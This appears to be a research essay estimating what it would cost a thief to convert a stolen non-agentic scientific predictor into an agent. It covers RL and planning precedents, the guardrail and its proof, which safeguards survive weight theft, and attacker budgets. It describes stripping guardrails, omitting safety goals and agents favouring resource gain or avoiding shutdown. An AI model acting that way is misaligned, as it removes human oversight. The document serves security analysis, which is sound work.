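| The fine-tuned model, with no KL penalty during RL | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The run from random weights failed because successes were too rare. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks half the time at random would manage this about once in 10^18 attempts.

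With RL, the model learned to mine diamonds if it had first been fine-tuned on videos of the early game, but otherwise failed even to smelt iron. These videos were a subset of those it had already trained on. Fine-tuning on them produced no new behaviours, but the model made crafting tables 2.5 times as often and planks six times as often. Baker and colleagues suspect that the original model was too unlikely to smelt iron for RL to discover the behaviour. As with Qu's language models, a short stage of imitation made whole sequences probable enough for RL to reinforce.

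The KL penalty mattered more in Minecraft than in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where it hardly constrained the final policy. The agent can't earn reward for smelting until it has learned to gather wood, stone and ore. Without the penalty, RL on those early steps erased later skills such as smelting before the agent could earn any reward for them.

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Network that labels actions | 32 A100 GPUs, 4 days | 3,100 |
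| Imitation of web video | 720 V100 GPUs, about 9 days | 156,000 |
| Fine-tuning on the early game | 16 A100 GPUs, about 2 days | 770 |
| RL | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, about 6 days | 11,500 |

RL took about 7% as many GPU-hours as imitation, but this understates RL's relative compute because, to save compute, the researchers ran it on a model with half as many parameters, trained for half as many passes through the videos. If pretraining that model took a quarter of the compute, RL used closer to 30% as much compute as its pretraining.

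GPU-hours also leave out the 8.2 million CPU-hours, which mostly went to running the game. Even at one cent per CPU-hour, those would cost $82,000, more than three times the cost of the GPUs at $2 an hour. When practice requires a slow simulator, running the simulator can cost more than training the network.

An agent can also reach diamonds without pretraining on human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of the Dreamer agent found at least one diamond while training from scratch. As it played, Dreamer learned a predictor of the game and practised inside that predictor. It took 100 million steps, compared with 16.8 billion frames in the VPT run, though its controls were simpler than a mouse and keyboard. At the end of training, it still found diamonds in just 0.4% of episodes. The VPT control therefore shows only that one RL method failed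 without a pretrained policy, and other methods may not need one. Minecraft has since become much easier for AI. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents built on a general-purpose model that finished the game.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: a video predictor and a planner

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) began with a predictor that did not model actions. The network trained on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden, and it learned to predict a numerical summary of the hidden parts rather than every pixel. This lets it track a moving object while ignoring details such as the position of each blade of grass.

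That model can't control a robot because it can't represent a robot's commands. The researchers therefore trained a second network of 300 million parameters on top of it, leaving the original model's weights unchanged. The second network takes the summary of the current camera image, the position of a robot arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the summary of the next image. They called the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

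The training data was less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It included failed attempts and had no rewards or labels for what the operator was trying to do. The published settings imply about 430 passes through this small dataset. A rough count of parameters and frames suggests that training took about 4 × 10^20 operations, or on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. The paper's figures imply roughly 60,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, so adding actions took perhaps 2% as much compute.

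To make the arm do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software then plans each movement as follows:

1. It converts the current camera image and the goal photograph into summaries, z and z_goal.
2. It samples 800 possible movements at random, each limited to about 13 centimetres.
3. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the summary that would follow each movement.
4. The software scores each movement a by the distance between the prediction and the goal, ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁. Here P is the prediction, s is the arm's position, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. A lower score is better.
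5. It keeps the ten best movements and samples 800 new ones from a distribution fitted to them. After ten rounds of this, it takes the average of the final distribution.
6. The arm carries out that one movement, the camera takes a new image, and planning starts again.

Each movement therefore required about 8,000 predictions, which took 16 seconds on one consumer GPU. The researchers tested the system on each task ten times in each of two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate people, first on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full dataset that supplied the 62 hours.

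| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

With 20 trials per task, small differences could be chance, but the gaps on grasping and placing the cup are too large for that. The comparison may still favour V-JEPA 2-AC, because the researchers tried several camera positions and kept one that worked well. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and its errors grew as the camera moved around the table.

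The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a realistic video generator with 7 billion parameters that Nvidia had trained on 20 million hours of video, but it did much worse as the predictor. Planning one movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many samples. The robot reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task.

People also did part of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three goal photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The software switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps and planned only one movement ahead. Planning further ahead is harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

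### Predicting actors and predicting events

The Go and Minecraft networks each estimate p(a|s), the probability that a person in situation s will take action a. This distribution is already a policy, and RL can reweight it towards success, as in the formula from the first section.

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts what will happen if a robot arm makes a given movement. Nothing in its training favours one movement over another, so it will predict the result of dropping a cup as readily as the result of placing it on a shelf. To act, it needs a set of possible actions, a way to score outcomes and a search procedure, but no RL.

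The two kinds of predictor need extra computation at different times. RL adds computation during training, after which the policy can act quickly. AlphaGo's first network, for example, chose a move in three milliseconds. A planner needs little or no further training, but it has to search again before every action.

RL stores a policy's goal in its weights, so giving the policy a new goal usually takes more training. V-JEPA 2-AC instead receives its goal as a photograph, which somebody can replace without changing the weights. Inspecting those weights would therefore not reveal what the robot was trying to do.

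Real predictors can fall between these two types. The Minecraft videos recorded only events until the labelling network added key presses. But V-JEPA 2 learned something about people's behaviour even from video without such labels. With a small added network to predict what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, its top five predictions included the correct action about 40% of the time.

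Text records both what people choose and what happens as a result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that in a language model the policy and the model of the world are the same network. A predictor trained only on protein structures or telescope images would learn to predict almost nothing but events, so it would need a planner or a newly trained policy before it could act. If its data also included laboratory notebooks, it would learn to predict researchers' decisions too.

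### Training a policy inside the predictor

A predictor of events can also serve as a simulator for training a policy. Researchers call a predictor used this way, or for planning, a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to find Minecraft diamonds in such a simulator, without playing the real game.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent trained in three stages. First, a 2-billion-parameter world model learned to predict video from past frames and actions, using the 2,541 hours of recorded play that OpenAI had released with VPT. Next, small networks added to the model learned to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, RL improved the policy on imagined play, in which the world model generated each frame, the policy chose an action,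 and the reward network scored the result. RL changed only the policy and a network that estimated future rewards, while the world model stayed frozen.

In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. A policy fine-tuned from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3 for training by imitation alone, so it had evidently learned much of what a player needs to know by predicting the game. Practice in the real game was more effective, since VPT's RL agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes after 1.4 million episodes of training.

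When Hafner and colleagues gave the model action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions 85% to 100% as well as it did with labels for all of them, depending on the measure. A model that learned actions only in Minecraft's ordinary world also predicted their effects fairly well in two other worlds that it had seen only in unlabelled video. Along with the 62 hours of robot data, this suggests that a predictor of events can learn to represent actions from a small amount of data.

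Three 2026 robotics papers reported similar gains from world models. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, RL with feedback from a world model raised success on four real tasks from 43% to 75%. *GroundedDream* trained a world model on only 80 real recordings, and RL inside it improved success on real tasks by 20 percentage points. *WEVO* compared practice in a world model with RL directly on the same real-robot data. Practice with 480 imagined attempts, which required no further use of the robot, led to average success of 75%, compared with 48% for direct RL.

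Each of these robots started with a policy trained on demonstrations, not a pure predictor of events. The starting policy still limited what RL could achieve. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), RL in a world model raised a fairly capable policy's average success from 59% to 71%, but raised a weaker policy's only from 11% to 19%. The weaker policy never succeeded on two of the four tasks, before or after RL.

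The world model also has to be accurate about the particular robot. *WorldSample* (2026) found that a general video model predicted the robot's behaviour poorly until the researchers adapted the model. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), practice in a less accurate model either failed to improve the policy or made it worse on two of four real tasks. Practice in a model that followed the robot's actions more faithfully improved the policy on all four. A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, just as it can exploit a flawed reward.

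Some newer systems learn to predict events and choose actions in the same network. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model to do both from the start. The model can act directly, or propose several actions and use its own predictions to choose among them. On long tasks, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 11% for earlier V-JEPA-style planners, and planned 32 times faster. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) teaches a general model of text and images to predict the results of its plans before acting, first from examples and then with RL. Both models contain a policy, so they can act without a separate planner.

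## A non-agentic scientific predictor after its weights are stolen

The robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC became an agent once software supplied possible movements, a goal and a search procedure. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of almost any statement, so similar software could use it for many more purposes.

In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue formally that training is very unlikely to give the predictor harmful goals of its own. They leave deliberate misuse out of scope, so the argument does not cover theft. What a thief could do depends on which other parts of the design they get with the weights.

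### A predictor and an explainer

An ordinary language model learns from raw text, in which a false claim can look just like a true one. For the Scientist AI, software would first sort the text into two kinds of record, a step LawZero calls contextualisation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as distinguishing "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems would become factual statements. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, for example, would enter the data as a true statement about what the society's website said in 2025.

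The predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y|x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. Training pushes Q towards

Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, and P₀ is a prior, a starting distribution that gives more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions. Pₙ is what someone who starts from P₀ should believe after using Bayes' rule to update on Dₙ.

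Outside mathematics and the hard sciences, the data would contain few factual statements. A second network, the explainer, therefore proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records. If a record shows that somebody claimed X, one of the proposals must be that X is true, and the predictor has to give it a probability. The explainer also helps after training. For example, it could propose several proof sketches for a mathematical conjecture, and the predictor would judge the steps and average the results.

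The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours one version of the predictor over another because of the effects its answers would have. Training uses only the fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between saved versions by how each performed after release.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this property with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The released prediction changes the probability of moving up, which stays between 25% and 75%. To steer the number to +5 from anywhere below, a predictor would have to push it up from both −3 and +3. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this because its pushes must mirror each other around zero, so if it pushes up from +3, it pushes down equally hard from −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number to zero, because that behaviour is symmetrical.

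A short program could use the same predictor to reach +5. It would run the predictor twice, assuming a released prediction of 75% and then 25%, and release whichever prediction moves the number in the right direction. The design requires the predictor to predict the outcome correctly in such cases, because an accurate forecast has to account for its own effects.

### The guardrail and the proof

A scaffold decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a harmful event H is if the answer q goes out and if it does not, given the context c, and computes

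Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold q))

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the program returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and the program would withhold the answer at any threshold up to that value.

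The main theorem concerns the predictor and the guardrail together. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, taken over the whole period of use, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount. Their bound holds at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For instance, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. That number is only illustrative. The theorem assumes that C exists, and the paper gives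 plausible arguments, but no proofs, that C and R are small.

The bound does not apply to someone who runs the predictor without its guardrail. It also concerns harm from wrong estimates, whereas a thief would usually want accurate ones. In the toxin example, the 55% figure may be accurate, and only the scaffold keeps it from the user. Improving the predictions therefore makes a stolen predictor more useful to the thief, even though it makes the guarded system safer.

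### Which safeguards come with the weights

The table assumes that a thief has copied the trained networks but none of the software around them.

| Safeguard | Where it lives | What the thief has |
|---|---|---|
| Telling claims from facts | Weights | The learned distinction, until further training changes it |
| Absence of hidden goals | Weights, as a result of the training process | A predictor without hidden goals, if training worked as intended |
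| Ban on training for consequences | Training process | Nothing, because the thief decides on any further training |
| Estimating harm | Weights | The ability, but no need to use it |
| Withholding harmful answers | Code | Nothing |
| Labelling new text by source | Code | Nothing, though a substitute is possible |
| No memory between questions | Design of the network | A network without memory, to which software can supply records |
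| Limits on users and questions | Code and access controls | Nothing |

The row on withholding answers matters most for security. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, so its weights contain at least some of what makes it refuse. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues state that the Scientist AI's predictor always returns a probability, and that they do not intend to release it without a guardrail because this could lead to misuse. LawZero says that the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

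A thief who also took the explainer would have a network that writes hypotheses and arguments in ordinary language. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the generator, do not hold it to the same safety standards as the predictor. They accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the predictor has to approve its output, a step that is also in the code. A thief without the explainer could probably use an open-weight language model to suggest ideas for the predictor to judge.

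### Making an agent without training

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) showed that a base model can act as an agent without any change to its weights. The researchers gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google, one or two worked examples of a task, each alternating between thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. The model continued the pattern for a new task, while software carried out each action it wrote and added the result to the prompt. This method beat earlier agents trained by imitation or RL by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld's household chores and by 10 on WebShop's shopping tasks.

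A program could use the Scientist AI in much the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that a user might build such a system by accident, and that feeding it new observations could give it situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.

Asking what an agent would do tends to produce the kind of action that agents in the data take. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a more direct method, which is to ask how likely each possible action is to achieve the goal. If G is the goal, c is everything observed so far and a is a possible action, the program chooses

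the action a with the highest Q(G | c, do(a))

where "do" means that the agent brings a about, so a is not merely evidence about the situation. Bengio would include a safety goal in the question as well, but someone with only the weights could leave it out.

In such a system, the predictor provides the intelligence, the tools let the system act, and the rule for choosing actions makes it goal-directed. The goal, G, is a sentence in the program, so changing it requires no training. If the original training worked, the predictor adds no hidden goal. The agent could still do harm that its user never requested, because gaining resources or avoiding shutdown may make G more likely, and the rule would then favour those actions.

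The rule is simplest to apply when a single action determines the outcome. On a task with 50 steps, the value of the first step depends on the other 49, so the question has to specify who will take them and how well. A predictor trained on many records of agents doing tasks might estimate that value, as AlphaGo's value network estimated the winner from a single position.

Searching for the highest score also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose one possible action in 10,000 would work, while one in 1,000 wrongly receives the same high score. About ten out of eleven top-rated actions would then fail. The safety case's guarantee that confident errors become rare applies only to the questions the predictor typically receives, and a search through thousands of odd plans may not be typical. Seeing the results of failed actions would help an agent recover, provided the failures were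 not too damaging.

### How much of the language-model evidence applies

Fornasiere and colleagues were writing about language models when they said that a predictor "can easily be given goal-directedness". The Scientist AI would learn from much of the same human text, but in a different form and with a different objective. Whether the earlier results apply to it depends on how much of a language model it would still contain.

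Judging by the safety case, the stolen predictor would probably contain most of a language model. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good predictor of this kind keeps the information needed for next-token prediction. For any unfinished text, one can ask it how probable it is that the text continues with a particular token. Those probabilities, taken over all possible tokens, are what a language model normally produces. Generating text this way would be slow, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program that halved the candidates with each question would need about 17 questions to pick one token. Bengio and colleagues present their claim as something a working system must achieve, and have not tested it.

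The training data would also describe much goal-directed behaviour, because most records would be communication acts and people communicate plans, instructions and code. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the data could include records of what agents did and what followed. A guardrail needs this information to predict whether an agent's next action will cause harm. A predictor that does this well can probably also predict whether the action will achieve its purpose.

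But ReAct's method would need changes to work with the Scientist AI. PaLM continued the examples in its prompt because it had learned to continue text. The Scientist AI would treat the same prompt as a record of what somebody wrote, and an instruction in it as a fact about the writer. It would return a number rather than text, so the scaffold would need a source of possible actions and would have to ask the Scientist AI at least one question about each.

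RL would also need actions to reinforce, and a network that returns only probabilities has none. A language model already writes text that software can treat as an action. A thief could apply RL to the explainer, or train a new network to choose actions and use the predictor as a simulator, as Dreamer 4 does with its model of Minecraft. That might still take little compute compared with pretraining, but R1-Zero's 4% is not a reliable estimate.

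Bengio and colleagues warn that their proofs no longer apply if the predictor is trained through interaction, with feedback on the consequences. Such training would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that they designed the system to avoid. A thief who trained it this way would therefore lose the assurance about hidden goals, one of the few safeguards that came with the weights.

A predictor could also know a lot about the world and still lack practical skills. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a year or two earlier, language models knew a lot but struggled to navigate a web page, and that fixing this took a lot of extra training. Bengio proposed including records of agents' actions in the data. That would make the Scientist AI more useful to its owners, but a thief would also need less training to give it practical skills.

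As of mid-2026, nobody had tested a Scientist AI at frontier scale, so nobody had measured how often one would complete a task with a simple scaffold. LawZero planned to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective and data.

The fine-tuned models would probably be much easier to convert than a Scientist AI trained from scratch. They would begin as language models, and fine-tuning might leave most of their old abilities in place. A single demonstration was often enough to unlock the password-locked models. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that fine-tuned models would lack the mathematical guarantees. The first large versions of Scientist AI are also likely to be fine-tuned, because training one from scratch costs far more.

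A scaffold seems more likely than a small amount of RL to turn a Scientist AI trained from scratch into an agent. A scaffold uses the predictor's existing output, and LawZero itself plans to build agents from it. It is much less certain how capable a thief's agent would be. That would depend on how good the proposed actions were, how accurate the predictor was on unfamiliar plans, and how many questions the thief could ask at each step.

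### LawZero's answer to misuse

LawZero does not claim that the design would protect itself after theft. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access to the Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts and not about the behaviour of agents. The rule against questions about agents would stop a user from asking, for example, what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions and any others likely to cause significant harm.

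Both limits are in the interface, so someone with the weights could ask the predictor what people would say or what an agent would do. These questions are the most direct ways to get a policy from it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures, legislation and international treaties, and say that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse.

Wiblin raised the criticism that such a predictor would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that LawZero intends to make the conversion itself, in a way that preserves the safety guarantees. In the planned system, the same network would choose actions and estimate their potential for harm. LawZero would train it on both tasks together so that it does not learn to favour actions whose harm it has underestimated. The network would also estimate how reliable each answer is, so the system could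 reject an action when the estimate of its harm is too uncertain.

This plan could help companies that want agents and would otherwise build less safe ones. It offers little protection against theft, because the guarantees depend on the same developer controlling both the agent and the guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that defending an imperfect guardrail against someone else's agent is "hopeless" in a completely adversarial case. He also acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and that the guarantees cover what the AI does of its own accord, not what bad people do with it.

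Publishing a method for building agents from the predictor could save a thief some research, since the thief could copy the method and leave out the safety goal. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic versions as a current research direction, and the safety case left proofs about them to future work.

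## What conversion would cost a thief

Nobody has built a large Scientist AI, so nobody can directly measure what converting one would cost. But we can make an order-of-magnitude estimate by assuming a size for the predictor and applying the range of RL shares from the language-model cases.

Suppose the stolen predictor took 10^26 operations to pretrain, which would make it a large model by current standards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 below this figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the count includes RL and other post-training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26.

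### From operations to dollars

Epoch AI converts operations into money with a simple formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10^14 useful ones, slightly more than DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining then costs

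10^26 / (3.5 × 10^14) = 2.9 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or 79 million GPU-hours, or about $160 million.

The next table multiplies that sum by four RL shares from earlier cases. Its last column gives the number of GPUs needed to finish the run in 90 days.

| RL share | Case it comes from | GPU-hours | Cost | GPUs for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | InstructGPT | 1.3 million | $2.6 million | 600 |
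| 4% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.2 million | $6.4 million | 1,500 |
| 10% | Epoch AI's example of a reasoning model | 7.9 million | $16 million | 3,700 |
| 100% | Grok 4, judging by xAI's launch chart | 79 million | $160 million | 37,000 |

These prices are probably somewhat low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the H100, a close relative of the H800, actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. By late November, the newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the work an H100 does in an hour would cost about $4 on a B200. Epoch's ranges of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15–35% utilisation imply that the pretraining run cost between $120 million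 and $560 million.

R1-Zero's 4% is a share of GPU-hours, so it already includes RL's less efficient use of chips. The other three figures leave this out because they are shares of operations. Applying Epoch's range of 5–20% utilisation for RL would roughly double those three costs, and the 1–10% range in its appendix would double them again.

However, R1-Zero's 4% may be too high for a predictor this large, which took about 30 times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3. If its developer scaled up the model and the dataset equally, each would be about 5.5 times as large as V3's, and the predictor would use about 200 billion parameters for each token. Repeating R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts with this predictor would take about 550,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.1 million, less than 1% of the cost of pretraining. Whether that many attempts would be enough depends on how often the predictor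 already succeeds. The 4% row allows for almost six times as many.

Fine-tuning costs far less than any of these runs. A thousand demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each, repeated five times, come to 50 million tokens. Training the predictor's 200 billion active parameters on them takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, or roughly $100 of GPU time. A run a hundred times less efficient would still cost only $10,000. A scaffold requires no training. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for some enhancements took less than 0.01% of pretraining compute, which would cost less than $16,000 here.

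### Hardware, staff and failed runs

A thief has to run the model as well as train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things that someone needs to abuse a model after stealing its weights: the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or $5 per million.

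That price assumes a fully occupied system. A sole user would have to rent enough GPUs to hold the model. If the predictor has 5.5 times V3's 671 billion total parameters, at one byte each, its weights take up 3.7 terabytes. The weights alone would fill nearly 50 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting 64 would cost about $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million a year.

Using a Scientist AI through a scaffold could take many tokens, because the scaffold has to query it about each possible action separately. Suppose the scaffold scores 100 actions at every step and each query takes 2,000 tokens. One step then uses 200,000 tokens and costs about $1 at RAND's price, so a task with a thousand steps costs about $1,000. Over enough tasks, training a policy that acts without scoring each option this way could be cheaper.

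RL on long tasks also requires environments. SemiAnalysis reported a price of $20,000 for an imitation of a commercial website, so a hundred would cost $2 million. Coding tasks drawn from public records would be cheaper, and a laboratory simulator might cost much more. Staff costs are harder to estimate. Assuming $400,000 each, ten engineers would add $4 million for a year's work, and a thief might struggle to find ten who were both competent and willing.

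The cost also includes runs that fail. Epoch AI compared what three companies spent on the final training of released models with their total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

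The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. If the same ratio held for a thief, a $6.4 million RL run would imply between $28 million and $67 million of compute. A year of hardware, environments and staff, at the sums above, would bring the total to between $35 million and $74 million. A thief whose first attempt succeeded would pay about $14 million.

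Epoch's evidence that followers need fewer experiments is weak. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that learns from the leaders, but Z.ai's share was barely larger than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because Epoch could not remove the Hailuo models' research costs from the total.

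Much of the three companies' experimentation concerned pretraining, which the thief would not repeat. DeepSeek has published its RL method along with some approaches that failed, and a thief could test the method on small open models before spending anything on the stolen one. If the stolen predictor is still mostly a language model, a budget of two to four times the cost of the final run seems more plausible than ten times. No RL method has been published for a Scientist AI trained from scratch, so the thief would have to do original research on a network that returns only probabilities.

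A thief who also took the developer's unpublished methods could close that gap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) extends the earlier work from weights to techniques. It points out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although others could sell it. It gives RLHF as an example. Anyone who had learned the method before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every later model more usable.

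The R&D ratio also affects what the theft is worth. If a developer spent $160 million on the final pretraining run, and that was between 9.6% and 22.6% of its spending on R&D compute, it spent between $700 million and $1.7 billion on R&D compute in total. The $160 million alone is more than MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year. Conversion therefore costs a small fraction of what the thief avoids paying on any of these estimates.

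### Downloading an agent instead

Developers such as Moonshot already publish the weights of capable agents. A thief who wants an agent that writes software or searches the web can download one legally, so converting a stolen predictor makes sense only if the result could do something those agents cannot.

A stolen general-purpose model may keep its advantage over open-weight models for only months. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trail stronger guarded ones by at least six months. If the lead is six months, a thief who takes that long to convert a predictor ends up with roughly what everyone else can download. A scientific predictor could keep its advantage longer if its accuracy came from data or a training method that open developers lacked.

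The thief could also leave the predictor as it is and connect it to an open-weight agent. The agent would propose actions and carry them out, while the predictor estimated which was most likely to work. This is the scaffold that Bengio described, with somebody else's model supplying the missing policy. Neither model would need further training, and the thief could replace the agent whenever a better one appeared.

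How much this would achieve depends on whether the agent fails through bad judgement or clumsy execution. Suppose a project requires 20 correct decisions. An agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time gets through all 20 in about 1% of attempts. If the predictor's advice raises its accuracy to 95%, the figure becomes 36%. But suppose the agent also has to carry out each decision, succeeds at this 90% of the time, and can't recover from a failure. Overall success then rises about thirtyfold, but only from 0.14% to 4.4%.

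Pairing therefore looks sufficient when the hard part is knowing what to try, as in choosing among experiments that a competent technician could perform. It adds less to software work, where an agent can fail on any of hundreds of small steps. For that work, a thief would gain more from training a policy or using the best open-weight agent alone. No study has tested pairing an agent with a Scientist AI, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and a predictor that judges unfamiliar plans poorly could make the agent worse.

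Anyone assessing the harm from theft should therefore compare the open-weight agent alone with the same agent plus the predictor. Considering only the predictor would understate the danger, while considering a fully converted agent might overstate it, because the open-weight agent already provides some of that ability.

### Individuals, criminals, companies and states

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one theft. Those budgets cover only the theft, but they give an idea of what each class could spend on conversion.

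| Attacker | People and time | Budget | What the same sum would buy after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | About eight hours on 64 GPUs |
| Professional hacker | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Three days on 64 GPUs, or fine-tuning on existing demonstrations |
| Criminal group | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Most of an RL run like R1-Zero's |
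| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, one year | $10 million | RL at 4% of pretraining, with little left for failures |
| State, for a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | RL at 100% of pretraining, or six pretraining runs |

An individual could afford the cheapest kinds of conversion but, unless they were an insider, would be unlikely to obtain the weights from a well-defended developer. RAND classes insiders with criminal groups because defending against them takes a similar effort, even though insiders have much less money. A researcher with access to the weights might need only a scaffold and a few thousand dollars.

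Criminal groups could pay for a modest RL run, but they would have to recruit people who can train large models. They would more likely use the predictor through a scaffold or sell the weights. A company has the staff and could afford $16 million, but it would face prosecution if it sold a product made from stolen weights. It might also struggle to hide the model's origin, since users found traces of Moonshot's Kimi in Cursor's Composer 2 soon after its launch. Most companies would do better to start from open weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's permission.

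A state that could spend $1 billion could pretrain its own predictor several times if it had enough chips. The theft would mainly save it time and let it skip the experiments that preceded the successful run. It could afford conversion at any of the four shares.

Someone other than the thief could convert the model. RAND notes that at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly. After a leak, anyone can attempt a conversion, and only one attempt has to succeed, because the converted weights can be copied as easily as the originals. An individual who could never pay for RL could then run an agent that a richer group had trained.

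### How well to guard a predictor without goals

RAND defines five security levels, each intended to stop a corresponding class of attacker. Security Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and Security Level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for Security Level 5.

Given the costs above, a predictor's lack of goals does not justify protecting it less than an agent. Software can use the predictor without any further training, and a full RL run costs a few percent of what it cost to train the predictor. The right level of protection depends on how much harm the predictor's knowledge could do when combined with the best available agent. If that harm would justify Security Level 4 for a chatbot with the same knowledge, it justifies at least that level for a Scientist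 AI, because its refusals are in separate code that a thief would not need to run.

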